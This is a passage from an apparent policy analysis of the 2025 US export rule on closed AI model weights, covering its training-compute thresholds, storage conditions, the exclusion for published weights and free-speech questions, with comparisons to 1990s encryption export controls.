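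Defenders of the controls can argue that this adjustment was possible only because the earlier limits had allowed time for it. Critics doubt that the controls achieved much, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, repeats their verdict that there was "little evidence" that the controls achieved their stated goals. The National Research Council's finding that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption is evidence against the critics, and it deserves some weight because most of the committee could see classified material. But a delay is useful only if the agencies learned something from the messages they could still read, or used the years to develop other methods, and any evidence of either would be classified. The council thought in 1996 that the benefits of freeing 56-bit products already outweighed the harm to intelligence gathering. The government did not free them without conditions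 until about two and a half years later.

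## The January 2025 rule on closed model weights

Twenty-five years after it lifted licence requirements for most commercial encryption exports, the Commerce Department again required licences for exporting files that anyone who held them could copy, this time AI model weights. The requirement was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but Commerce announced before the May compliance date that it would not enforce it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

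Most of the rule dealt with chips. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with broad exceptions for companies in 18 allied countries. Most other countries each had a quota through 2027 equal to about 165,000 chips that just met the main performance threshold. Companies with approved data centres had separate quotas that did not count towards the national total, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

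### The reasons and the legal basis

BIS relied partly on a February 2024 assessment in which the Director of National Intelligence said that AI models could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data, which might give an amateur laboratory protocols and troubleshooting help.

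The rule singled out model weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can work them out. Someone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily.

BIS also worried that a leak would be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights once could keep the model's full abilities indefinitely and pass copies to others. BIS cited evidence of diversion only for chips, which Chinese companies had reportedly bought through foreign subsidiaries. It argued that the danger was greater for weights because a thief can send a file anywhere instantly.

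But BIS accepted that developers might need to store copies of American models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It therefore controlled where the weights were and who held them, and put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to the model. This approach followed the bureau's earlier opinions on cloud computing.

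The rule's legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce keep a list of controlled items and require licences for exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. According to GAO, the department also has sole responsibility for investigating violations of the act and of the EAR. The act directs officials to focus on technologies that could pose a serious threat to national security, and also to preserve American technological leadership. BIS cited national security to justify the control and technological leadership to justify its exceptions.

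The act also exempts export rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing a regulation. BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", putting it into effect first and inviting comments afterwards. The docket listed 67 comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### Which weights needed a licence

The new code, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Parameters meant every value the model learned during training. BIS used the number of operations as a rough proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

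To apply the test, a developer had to count the arithmetic in the whole training process, including any later fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular task. Collecting and sorting the data did not count. The rule illustrated the method with a very simple network that has *N* weights:

- Passing one piece of data forward through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each weight, or 2*N* operations.
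- The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes 4*N*.
- Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes 6*ND* operations.

By this formula, a language model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words).

The rule sometimes counted operations spent on other models, to stop developers from staying below the threshold by training a large model and then using its output to train a second one with less computation. If more than a tenth of the second model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the first model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, if the first model took 9 × 10^25 operations and the second took 2 × 10^25, neither would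 reach the threshold alone, but the second would count as having more than 1.1 × 10^26 and would need a licence. A developer who used several unpublished models in this way counted only the one whose training took the most operations.

The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. A company could decide for itself whether a model qualified for this exclusion, relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. Alternatively, it could ask BIS to classify the model.

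Companies often train a published model further without publishing the result. The new version stayed outside the control unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulatory text used 2.5 × 10^25.) A hospital that adapted an open model to medical records would have stayed far below this limit. A developer that added 5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 would have exceeded it, and the total would also have passed 10^26, so the new weights would have been controlled.

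### Who could receive a copy

The licence requirement applied to every destination, including Canada and Britain. The main relief was a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). Its text is in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. For weights, AIA depended mostly on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The eligible places were the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. The list excluded the other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel and India.

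| Recipient's headquarters | Where it keeps the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States or a listed ally | Any country except those in the last column of exclusions below | No individual licence if the storage meets the security conditions |
| United States or a listed ally | Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China | Individual licence required |
| Anywhere else | Any country | Individual licence required, with a presumption of denial |

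The exclusions in the first row are Macau and the embargoed countries listed in the second row. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it.

BIS described its review policy inconsistently. In one passage of the rule's introduction, it applied a presumption of denial to every application for weights, but in another it promised a presumption of approval for the listed allies. The regulatory text contained only a presumption of denial for recipients based anywhere other than the United States or a listed ally. It stated no presumption for an American company that wanted to keep weights in China, although BIS suggested in the introduction that it would normally refuse such applications.

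The rule was more lenient about giving foreign employees access to model weights than about exporting the weights themselves. Permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed ally could work with the weights without a deemed-export licence, whatever their nationality. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so without this exemption they might have needed many licences just to continue their ordinary work.

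### The storage conditions

License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) required recipients to protect the weights from theft, even in allied countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took these conditions from three paragraphs of its security guidelines for approved data centres.

The first paragraph covered the building and its computer systems. The data centre had to meet the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The main server rooms could not have windows. The operator needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

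The second dealt with the weights themselves. The operator had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used, log how people used the system, and limit how quickly data could leave through each connection. Any connection fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could give access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Even a connection of about one megabit per second, slower than many home internet connections, could carry the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model in that time.

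The third paragraph required operators to vet staff and watch for insider threats. They could not give unescorted access to the data centre to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. Former employees of private companies based in those places needed extra vetting.

Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet all three sets of conditions, eight months after the licence requirement was due to apply. During those months companies could apparently have used AIA for weights in data centres that did not yet meet the standards. AIA required certificates and reports only for chips. Companies had to keep records when they copied weights under it, but they did not have to send BIS a certificate or notice beforehand.

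### Weights trained outside the United States

American export law normally covers items that are in the United States, come from it or contain enough controlled American material. A model trained in France by a French company might meet none of these tests. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, which extended its authority to some models based on the hardware used to train them.

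The rule worked through a chain of products. For example, an AI chip made in Taiwan with American technology or software was subject to the EAR under an existing foreign direct product rule. If a French company installed thousands of these chips in a data centre near Paris, BIS treated the data centre as a "plant" and the chips and servers as its "major components". If the company then used them to train a closed model with 10^26 or more operations, the weights also became subject to the EAR, wherever the company wanted to send them.

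The model remained under the control even if the company modified it further, for example by fine-tuning the weights on other hardware or quantising them (storing each number with less precision to make the file smaller).

The rule gave BIS authority over foreign-made weights but did not make it illegal to train or possess them. The French company needed a licence or an exception only when it sent the weights to another country or transferred them to someone else in France. BIS justified this authority by saying that nobody could train such a large model without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with American technology.

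The rule would have been hard to enforce against a company that ignored it, because a copied file does not pass through customs. BIS had more influence over companies that still needed chips. It could revoke a data centre's approved status or refuse further chip licences if the operator broke the conditions. Those conditions required approved operators to get BIS's agreement before training a model above the threshold outside the United States and the listed allies, or for a customer based elsewhere. Operators could fine-tune an existing controlled model if this took no more than 25 percent of its original training operations.

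### Training models for foreign customers

A foreign company could also rent chips from an American cloud provider and train its model in the United States. If the provider gave the finished weights to the company's American subsidiary, the weights would still be in the country, but the subsidiary could send them to its parent abroad in seconds.

BIS dealt with this through a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate before going ahead with a transaction. The new flag applied when a cloud provider helped train a controlled model for a company that had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the listed allies. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence where one was required or tell the customer to apply. BIS warned that a provider that went ahead might be guilty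 of aiding a violation if the customer later exported the weights without permission.

The red flag did not ban such training in the United States, and a customer that intended to keep its weights there did not need a licence. But the provider had to judge the customer's intentions and had little ability to check what happened to the file afterwards.

### Three cases

**An American developer copies its weights to its own servers in Ireland.** This is an export even though the developer keeps ownership and control. The worldwide licence requirement applies, but AIA allows the copy because the developer has its headquarters in the United States. The Irish data centre must meet the storage conditions. The rule then allows customers anywhere to use the model through an API, unless another restriction, such as sanctions, applies to them.

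**The same developer copies the weights to its own servers in Brazil.** Brazil is not on the list, but AIA still applies because it depends on where the developer is headquartered. If the developer instead gives a copy to a Brazilian company, it needs a licence, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. If the developer rents server space from a Brazilian hosting firm, the need for a licence would probably depend on whether the firm itself received the weights. AIA does not apply if the developer moves its own servers to China.

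Suppose a foreign company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips made with American technology. The weights are subject to the EAR, and what the company can do with them depends on who receives them. A French developer could copy them to its own servers in France, Ireland or Brazil under AIA if the storage is secure enough. A developer from the United Arab Emirates, which is not on the list, would need a licence to send them to its own office in London, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. AIA would let the same developer send the weights to a British bank with suitable storage, because the bank is headquartered in a listed country. The developer could also keep the weights at home and sell access over the internet.

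### How the design differed from the encryption rules

Like the encryption rules, the AI rule required licenses to transfer copies and gave friendly countries easier treatment. It listed fewer European countries than the October 2000 encryption rule, which had included Poland and the whole European Union, but companies from listed countries received the easier treatment almost anywhere they operated. The closest precedent for this was the December 1998 encryption rule, which let American companies supply their foreign subsidiaries with encryption products of any key length.

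The government worried mainly that encryption customers would use the products to hide their messages. It did not require a foreign bank to guard its copy of a web browser, since millions of other people could have one too. With model weights, BIS was more concerned that someone would steal them from a trustworthy recipient. AIA therefore set security conditions for storing the weights, whereas the main encryption exception, ENC, usually required a technical review of the product before its first export.

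The AI rule also had no mass-market category like the one the EAR still have for encryption. Ordinary customers use closed models remotely, which the rule already allowed, so such a category would have covered little unless developers started selling large models for customers to run on their own machines.

The two sets of rules differed most in how they treated foreign products. In the 1990s, a cipher written in Germany without American help did not come under American export law just because the programmer used an American computer. BIS could try to reach foreign AI models through hardware because training them took thousands of specialised chips, most of which depended on American technology. It also considered foreign supply when it set the threshold, and left smaller models uncontrolled partly because buyers could already get them from foreign sources. Clinton's 1996 order had denied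 encryption exporters the right to argue that similar products were already available abroad. The hardware rule still would not have covered a model trained abroad on chips made without American technology.

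## Training-compute thresholds, 2023 to 2026

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the figure of 10^26 operations before BIS put it in the January 2025 rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with just over a fifth of that amount of computing.

### From a reporting duty to a licence requirement

The executive order required developers only to report models above the threshold to the government. It also covered companies that rented out very large computing clusters, defined, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), as those capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with fast connections between the machines. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a week after BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement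 at the same threshold.

Other lawmakers chose different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but the governor vetoed the bill. California then enacted SB 53 in September 2025, with a threshold of 10^26 operations that includes later fine-tuning. Proposals for international agreements differ far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four specify a compute limit above which they would ban training, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

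*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the executive order's figure arbitrary, much as the National Research Council had found no analytical basis for 40 bits. For its own threshold, BIS cited the foreign supply of smaller models and pointed out that companies already stored the weights of such models all over the world, so a lower threshold would have achieved little. Government experts also agreed that the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced existing models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS's reasons explain why it set the threshold just above existing models, but they do not show that the danger starts there rather than at half or three times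 the figure.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

BIS based its use of compute as a proxy on evidence that AI researchers had compiled. Researchers disagree about whether a larger model or more data is the better use of a given budget, but they generally agree that more compute gives better results if the architecture stays the same. Compute is also convenient for regulators because it is a single number that developers fix before training starts, so a company knows early whether it will need a licence.

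The condition about architecture matters a lot because two companies with different methods can get quite different results from the same number of operations. BIS observed that developers of closed models had proprietary techniques that gave them more capability for the same amount of computing.

Outsiders also find the number hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two quantities an outsider needs for the calculation. When these are missing, Epoch AI often works backwards from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its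 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but it considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible, a range that includes values on both sides of BIS's threshold.

### How the 2025 threshold was meant to move

BIS expected open models to keep improving, and saw no point in controlling a closed model once anyone could download a better one. In the introduction to the rule, it therefore promised to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open model. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would decide which open model was best, using an aggregate of common benchmarks.

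The control-list entry, however, compared training operations rather than ability. Suppose that matching the best open model takes 5 × 10^25 operations. The entry then exempts closed models below that figure, none of which need a licence anyway. A closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations stays under control even if it is worse than the open one. The exemption could raise the threshold only once matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations, and BIS knew of no open model of that size in January 2025. The threshold could also fall back as published training methods became more efficient.

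### The calculation for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, was a strong open model far below the line. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Only these active parameters take part in the arithmetic, so they are the *N* in the formula 6*ND*. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

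6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a thirtieth of 10^26. To reach the line with the same design, DeepSeek would have needed some 450 trillion tokens. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high but still below the line.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released five months before DeepSeek's V3, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, more than 11 times as many as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the Llama model on most benchmarks. If V3 was the best open model in January 2025, a developer needed no more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to match it, so the number of operations that determined BIS's exemption had fallen even though open models had improved.

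### A fixed line over three years

The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the month after BIS issued the rule. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 contains 33 models above 10^25 but gives estimates above 10^26 for only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are listed without a compute estimate. By the summer of 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

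The actual number in late 2026 is probably much higher than the few confirmed cases. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by 2030. It counted a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so a regulator who treated each version separately would have more models to oversee.

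Training has also become more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, although the data were consistent with anything from five to 14 months. In Epoch AI's test of its own method, the benchmark scores of DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, were typical of a model trained with 4.6 times as much computing, though part of that gap may be error in the method.

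The table applies the eight-month figure to a model that needed exactly 10^26 operations in January 2025. The last column starts from half the threshold, the level Perkins Coie gave, and assumes fivefold yearly growth, because Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading language models has grown at that rate since 2020.

| Time after January 2025 | Operations needed for the same performance | Largest training run on trend |
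|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^27 |

After three years, the leading developers would be using about 60 times the threshold. A developer using one twenty-third of the threshold could match the model that BIS originally wanted to control. That developer would need about a sixth of the threshold if the halving time were 14 months, and less than a hundredth if it were five months. The growth column is also uncertain, because Grok-3 was far ahead of the trend and the known record then barely moved for more than a year.

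### Distillation, reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that a count of training operations partly or wholly misses. One is distillation, training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. BIS's rule did not count the larger model's training if its weights were published, and otherwise assumed that the developer knew the figure. But a company that distils a competitor's closed model through an API usually does not know how many operations the competitor used. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes always adding the larger model's full training to the smaller model's total. This would deal with published models, but a small model that had learned only a little from a very large one would get the same high total as a close imitation.

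In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the good answers. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 largely this way, and R1 was much better at mathematics and programming, though its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS's total included reinforcement learning, but an outsider who estimates compute by multiplying parameters by tokens will miss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute, the computing spent on the first and usually largest stage of training, as a good example of a proxy that went wrong, because later stages and the computing spent on each answer have become more important. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-5's pre-training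 alone would not have reached the threshold.

A user can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 with these methods. The hundredfold saving is illustrative, not measured. *Beyond Training* also compared the existing threshold laws and found that none places any duty on computing at the time of use. In its conditions for approved data centres, BIS expressly allowed them to rent out chips for running models, and promised to keep this legal unless the government imposed equivalent limits inside the United States, according to the text on AGORA.

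Extra computing when a model runs can help it stay under a training threshold, but the user pays for that computing with every question instead of once. Epoch AI has found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, so this expense is shrinking. The user still needs chips, which a government can restrict even where a threshold for weights has no effect.

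### Comparison with key length

The encryption limits permitted products with keys below a certain length, but those products became worthless once faster computers could break them. A compute threshold exempts models below it and controls those above. Over time, growth in training compute brings more models under control, including many that are no longer remarkable, while more efficient training allows models just as capable as the controlled ones to stay below the threshold.

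Officials could fix an outdated limit on encryption key length by raising it, but a compute threshold cannot be fixed so simply. Raising the threshold exempts unremarkable large models but still misses efficient small ones. Lowering it enough to cover those would also cover many harmless models.

The compute threshold also becomes outdated faster than a key-length limit. Progress in chips cut the cost of a key search to about a quarter every three years. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of about 23 in the same time. Key length was also easier to verify, because the State Department could confirm it with a vector test, whereas BIS would have had to rely largely on a developer's own records to check training compute.

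How much the escapes matter depends on the control's purpose. A government that wants to preserve a lead over foreign rivals loses little when someone reproduces a three-year-old model, because the rivals probably have something as good. But if the government wants to keep a terrorist group from getting help with a biological weapon, a model that was dangerous in 2025 will be about as dangerous in 2028. BIS cited both purposes, but a threshold that rises with the best available models suits only the first purpose.

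### A first filter and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds generally accept that the thresholds are a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as an initial filter, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends them for identifying models that need closer evaluation. Such a filter is easy to apply and spares nearly all developers any paperwork. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that the threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems.

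This is a good defence of the executive order, which required developers above the threshold to report. It works less well for the 2025 rule, under which a developer above the threshold could face a presumption of denial. Apart from the comparison with open models, that rule had no second stage to determine whether the model could do anything dangerous.

The defence also depends on officials revising the threshold. The EU's AI Act allows changes to its threshold but contains no formula for them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. If the compute needed to train a model to a given capability halved every eight months, training would become about 500 times as efficient in the six years that American officials took to raise the export limit on encryption keys from 40 bits to 56.

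Regulators could account for more efficient training methods by using "effective compute", which multiplies the actual number of operations by the gain in efficiency. A model trained with 10^25 operations, using methods 23 times as efficient as those of 2025, would count as 2.3 × 10^26. Regulators would have to measure the efficiency of methods that companies keep secret.

Tests of what a model can do avoid this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger protection, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. Such tests suit export controls better than they suit rules on training, because an exporter already has a trained model to test before exporting its weights. But the result depends on how skilfully the testers draw out the model's abilities, and a company testing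 its own model has an incentive to get a low score.

A ranking of models would update without officials revising it. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a 12-month threshold but acknowledges that time-based limits have their own problems. BIS took a similar approach to chips in the 2025 rule, setting quotas for some approved data centres about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. For weights, a ranking would make a company's duties depend on what its competitors released, and a dangerous model would no longer be controlled once better ones had appeared.

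The government can also restrict individual models by name instead of applying a general test, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Such an order needs no proxy and can take effect immediately. However, officials must first learn what each model can do, and they must act again for every new one. Developers cannot tell in advance which models the government will restrict.

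## The exclusion for open weights compared with the one for encryption source code, 2024 to 2026

The training-compute threshold in the January 2025 rule applied only to weights that a developer kept private, so anyone could publish the weights of a model of any size without a licence. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), the press release for the rule, described open-weight models as "not subject to controls". Under the encryption rules of 1996, posting a cipher program on an ordinary website counted as exporting a controlled item.

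### Why BIS left published weights alone

The EAR do not cover most published technology and software. *The Parting Blow*, a client alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a new entry on the control list could not cover published weights unless BIS also changed that general provision. The press release listed the exclusion for published weights among the rule's licence exceptions. This is slightly misleading because they were not controlled at all, and their publishers did not have to meet an exception's conditions.

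BIS could have changed the general rule for weights, as Clinton did for encryption in 1996. It decided not to because it judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. That judgement depended heavily on conditions in January 2025, when BIS knew of no open model above the threshold and the best closed models were more capable than the best open ones.

Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had reported on the question in July 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restrictions on open weights at that time or to rule them out for the future. The agency wanted to know the marginal risk, the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. It added that a ban would cut off much of the research needed to measure that risk.

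NTIA advised the government to monitor open models instead. For each danger, officials would choose measurable warning signs, set a level at which to consider acting, and prepare possible responses. They would also test closed models, whose abilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best before this period ends, because an ability may be impossible to remove once an open model has it. The possible responses went as far as a complete ban on public distribution, and NTIA named export law as one possible authority for them.

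This plan requires officials to notice a danger, agree that it is serious and issue a rule, all in the time available. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks.

Even so, the exclusion was not certain in advance. According to CEPA, neither a reporting rule that BIS published in September 2024 nor a stalled bill in Congress to strengthen controls on AI distinguished between open and closed models. Microsoft and Google argued that restricting open models would damage global collaboration on research and safety. Meta argued that controls would deprive the United States of a chance to set global standards. All three companies had an interest in the outcome because, according to NTIA, they had released model weights.

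In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it did not plan to publish. The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to a leak reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argued that their developers should still have to reduce the risks. If the leak is accurate, the framework could serve part of NTIA's plan, since tests of closed models give early warning about open ones, but it would not help officials judge a particular open release.

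### One customer or everyone

The exclusion had the odd result that publishing a model's weights was less restricted than sending them to a single foreign customer. A Californian developer that wanted to give a bank in Brazil a copy of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. If the developer had instead posted the weights on a public website, it would have needed no licence, even though the bank and anyone in China could then have downloaded them.

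The security guidelines in the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) for companies that BIS had approved to run data centres abroad also exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An operator therefore had to guard a closed model with windowless walls and narrow network connections, but the model's owner could lawfully publish it. The word "intentional" presumably meant that operators could not use the exemption to excuse a leak.

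*The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guarding a factory while its blueprints are available online. If anything, the comparison understates the oddity, because published weights are much closer to the factory's finished product than to its blueprints.

The rule made more sense in practice than it might seem. Publishing a model means giving up the exclusive right to sell it, so most developers with a valuable model have a strong reason to keep it private. BIS was mainly worried that models their owners meant to keep secret would be stolen or diverted, and a licence requirement with storage conditions addresses that risk. The EAR also treat many other technologies this way. A company may need a licence to send an unpublished design to one foreign firm but not to publish it. The exclusion for published weights was a serious gap only if a developer chose to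 publish a dangerous model, and the rule offered no protection against that.

A model that people call "open" did not necessarily qualify for the exclusion. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that this depended on the model's licence, meaning the developer's contract with users rather than a government permit. A licence that lets anyone copy and share the weights but forbids certain uses would probably have met the EAR definition of published material. One that gives the weights only to approved researchers, who may not share them, would not have met it.

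### The two exemptions side by side

| | Encryption source code | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must publish | The source code. Under the 2000 rule, the owner also could not charge a royalty on commercial products built with it. | The weights, without restrictions on passing them on. The training data, code and methods can stay secret. |
| Notice to the government | Required from 2000, by the time of publication. Since March 2021, required only for non-standard cryptography. | None |
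| Ready-to-use versions | Not covered in January 2000. Covered since October 2000 if the matching source code qualifies and the compiled program is also free, or costs no more than its distribution. | Covered, because the weights are themselves the working part of the model |
| Whether the government can withdraw it | Yes, by amending the EAR | Yes, by amending the EAR, but people keep the copies they have already downloaded |

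Clinton's order took encryption out of the general rule on published software, and the government needed several more rules, over more than two decades, to put most of it back. The general rule covered published weights from the start. When BIS removed its classification code for closed weights in November 2026, the exclusion for published technology remained because it had never depended on that code.

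The encryption exemption also gives the public more to inspect. A programmer can check published source code for mistakes or back doors. Someone who downloads weights gets a working model but cannot tell by reading them how the developer made it or what it will do.

Requiring notice of large open releases would be a fairly light way to carry out NTIA's advice. Officials would learn of each release but could not refuse it, as with encryption code after 2000. But a notice that arrives on the day of publication comes when the lead time NTIA described has run out. It would have to come earlier to be useful for more than record-keeping, and a compulsory waiting period would start to resemble a licence.

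### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a license to publish model weights would raise the free-speech question that courts considered for encryption code in Bernstein and Junger. Both appeals courts relied on the fact that programmers use source code to communicate, and neither ruled on files that people do not read, such as model weights.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that this difference is decisive. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. In one respect, weights are even further from ordinary writing than object code is. A compiler produces object code from text a programmer wrote, but no programmer chose the individual numbers in a set of weights. The comparison with a musical score that helped Junger is also less useful for weights, because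 nobody can read a trillion of them the way a trained musician reads a score.

An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, takes the opposite view. It argues that language models are models of human expression, and that they have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because of how they are made and what they consist of. A law restricting them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American constitutional law. The essay concedes that this is contestable.

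The difficulty with this view is identifying a speaker. A chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle even though the user and everyone at the company that built it disagree. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses this example to argue that such an answer is not a communication from one human to another. Salib, writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, similarly argues that protected speech requires a protected speaker. He would still give AI outputs the weaker protection that applies when the government regulates listening, or tools such as loudspeakers. *AI Safety Laws* also does not claim that weights lack all First Amendment protection.

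A developer challenging a ban would probably do best with evidence like Bernstein's that specialists use the material to communicate. Some AI researchers use software to study weights and learn how a model works, and they publish weights so that others can check their results. But they treat the weights more as an object of study than as a message from whoever trained the model, so this evidence is weaker than Bernstein's.

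*The Open Weight Paradox* describes long-standing protection for code as a genuine constitutional barrier to controls on published weights. The encryption cases do not support so firm a claim, because a court could accept all of *Junger* and still hold that weights are not speech.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme to license them should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible because a court might not decide the question until years after licensing began, and could then strike down a scheme that lacked the protections.

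*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still sets out what a licensing scheme would need: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden of proof on the government. Judge Fletcher found most of these missing from encryption licensing. Export licensing would still have trouble meeting these requirements because the President has no deadline for deciding an appeal and, as Cremean (2026) points out, courts generally defer to the government on export controls.

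According to NTIA, a restriction based on what a model can do, such as evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges than one based on what it expresses. The 2025 rule was even less vulnerable to legal challenge because it did not restrict publication. A company that sends a secret file to a business partner has a much weaker free-speech claim than a researcher who wants to post the same file on a public website.

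### What export law can reach after publication

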